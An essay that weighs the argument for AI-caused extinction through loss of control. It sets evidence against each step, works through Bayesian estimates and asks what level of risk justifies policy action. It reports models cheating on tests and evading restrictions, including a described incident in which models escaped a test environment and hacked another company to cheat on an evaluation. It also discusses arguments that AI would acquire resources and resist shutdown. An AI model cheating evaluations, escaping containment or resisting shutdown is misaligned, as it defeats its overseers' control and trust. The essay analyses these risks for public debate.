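The usual argument for extinction through loss of control has four steps: AI becomes far more capable, some capable systems behave in ways their makers did not intend, people permanently lose control of them, and everyone dies. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) challenges the links in a similar chain, from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment. The evidence on the early steps has changed a good deal since it was written.

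| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities grow rapidly | Gold-medal mathematics, longer tasks, expert-level hacking | Yes, and so far correct |
| Capable AI behaves in unintended ways | Models cheat on tests and evade restrictions | Yes, in a limited form |
| People permanently lose control | Early warnings and temporary escapes | No |
| Humanity dies out | Arguments and analogies | No |

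Capabilities are the easiest part to check. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Models have improved greatly since then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. AI now speeds up AI research, which is the first stage of what Good described. It is still unclear whether this will become an explosion or run into limits, such as shortages of electricity or data.

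In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). Bostrom had warned that a system might achieve its assigned goal in a harmful way that nobody foresaw. The researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown, because both help achieve almost any goal. To the theorists' credit, they made these predictions well before this evidence of unintended behaviour appeared.

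The Hugging Face break-in supports only part of their theory. It is strong evidence that capable models can do serious things their makers forbid, but much weaker evidence that they will try to take power. Developers train models by rewarding success, and a model trained this way might exploit any gap in a test even if it had no lasting aims and would never resist being switched off. A correct prediction can also come from a wrong theory, as when Meckel correctly predicted that human embryos would have gill-like slits but was wrong about why.

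The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either impossible or extremely costly. Nothing suggests that the July escape was that serious. In February the report judged that existing systems could not cause such an outcome, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), but that was five months before the break-in and should provide little reassurance now. The Singapore group says that behaviour that undermines human control has become a major obstacle to safety testing, and calls it an early warning.

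Even a permanent loss of control would not necessarily kill everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for outcomes ranging from oppressive futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity. AI might also cause extinction while under human control, if someone used it to make a biological weapon. The four steps don't cover that route, so it needs a separate estimate.

How much the tested steps should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. Suppose a believer gave the four steps chances of 90%, 80%, 20% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened. A sceptic agreed about the last two, but gave the first two only 20% and 50%:

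believer: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 4.3%

sceptic: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6%

If events confirm the first two steps completely, both people should estimate the risk at 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The believer's estimate barely changes, while the sceptic's rises tenfold. These numbers are invented, and the July incident did not fully confirm the second step. But people who used to dismiss the danger because they thought machines would never be capable enough, or would do as they were told, should revise their views much more than people who expected trouble all along. Someone whose doubts were always about the last two steps can reasonably keep most of them.

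### How the idea spread

Researchers and the public came to the idea in different ways. Coxon's warning of September 2026 got a hundred million views. Jan Leike had said nearly the same thing when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and 6.1 million people viewed his post. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to anger about data centres, which most Americans had come to oppose by the spring of 2026, and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is almost no evidence of whether Coxon was right. The Hugging Face break-in, which Garfinkle also mentions, is a reason for concern whether or not a post about it goes viral.

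The public's route therefore looks like the one that made Ehrlich famous. The researchers' route has more in common with the discovery that CFCs destroy ozone, where theorists gave a warning and measurements followed. But chemists could measure the ozone layer itself getting thinner, while AI researchers have measured only the early steps towards the harm they fear. The claim about extinction also hasn't passed an outside check, unlike the claim that a bacterium causes ulcers. Sceptics can repeat tests of whether models cheat, but they can't test whether humanity would survive a superintelligence, because if it didn't, nobody would be left to report the result.

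### One update, two sets of assumptions

Freitas-Groff's averages can serve as priors for extinction by 2070, and the odds formula then shows what the acceptance of the concern adds. On favourable assumptions, start at 4%. Suppose that specialists would come to take the danger seriously in 50% of cases where AI was going to cause extinction and in 10% of cases where it was not. The likelihood ratio is 5:

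4/96 × 5 = 20/96, or about 17%

Unfavourable assumptions would put the starting probability of extinction from AI at 0.03%. They would also have commercial interest, shared influences and the appeal of doom persuading specialists 60% of the time if extinction was coming and 50% of the time if it wasn't. The specialists' belief would then be only 1.2 times as likely if extinction was coming, which would raise the probability to 0.036%.

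| Prior | Acceptance is informative (ratio 5) | Acceptance is nearly uninformative (ratio 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.036% |

The lower ratio may be closer to the truth. If specialists agree only that the danger deserves attention, they can be right even in the many cases where it never materialises, so their agreement is weaker evidence that it will. Anyone who has already allowed for the Hugging Face break-in should also use a lower ratio, since some specialists were reacting to it.

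Changing the prior changes the answer by a factor of more than a hundred, while changing the weight given to mainstream acceptance changes it by a factor of about four. So a fringe idea's acceptance does very little to settle the question. Most of the disagreement comes from which reference class people choose and how they judge the two untested steps.

The calculation is better for showing that extreme views lack support. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. To get there from 4%, someone would need evidence about 240,000 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't, and nothing observed so far is nearly that strong. To go from 0.03% down to one in a million, someone would need evidence about 300 times as likely if doom isn't coming as if it is. A list of failed prophecies isn't enough, because the low prior already reflects those failures. Hinton's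 estimate of 10% to 20% can be reached on favourable assumptions, though he describes such figures, presumably including his own, as wild guesses.

### What level of risk would justify action

How likely extinction is and how much risk to accept are separate questions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. People can also choose not to fly, but nobody can opt out of an extinction risk from AI.

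Far smaller risks would justify some kinds of action. Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.036%, is an expected loss of about 2.9 million lives in a population of 8 billion. A measure that reduced the risk by a tenth would save about 290,000 lives. If a life is worth $1 million, well below the figure American regulators use, the measure would be worth up to $290 billion. A person can therefore think extinction very unlikely and still want governments to pay for testing, monitoring and research, like the geologist who wants a volcano watched at odds of one in fifty. Counting future generations would strengthen the case. The calculation assumes that the measure works, which is a large assumption when the danger is so poorly understood.

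Expensive measures need a higher probability. Pessimists Archive objects that slowing AI down would kill people whom AI-designed drugs could have saved. Suppose that a long pause cost 5 million lives in this way and halved the risk of extinction. It would save more lives than it cost if the risk was above:

5 million ÷ (0.5 × 8 billion) = 0.125%

The pause is easily worthwhile if the probability is 17%, but it does more harm than good if the probability is 0.036%. If it only moved the research to less careful developers, it could be harmful at any probability.

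Ehrlich's wager left out harms of this kind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The dilemma is less severe for measures that governments can reverse. They can lift a pause or relax a testing rule if the danger turns out to be small, but India could not undo the harm to the people it sterilized.
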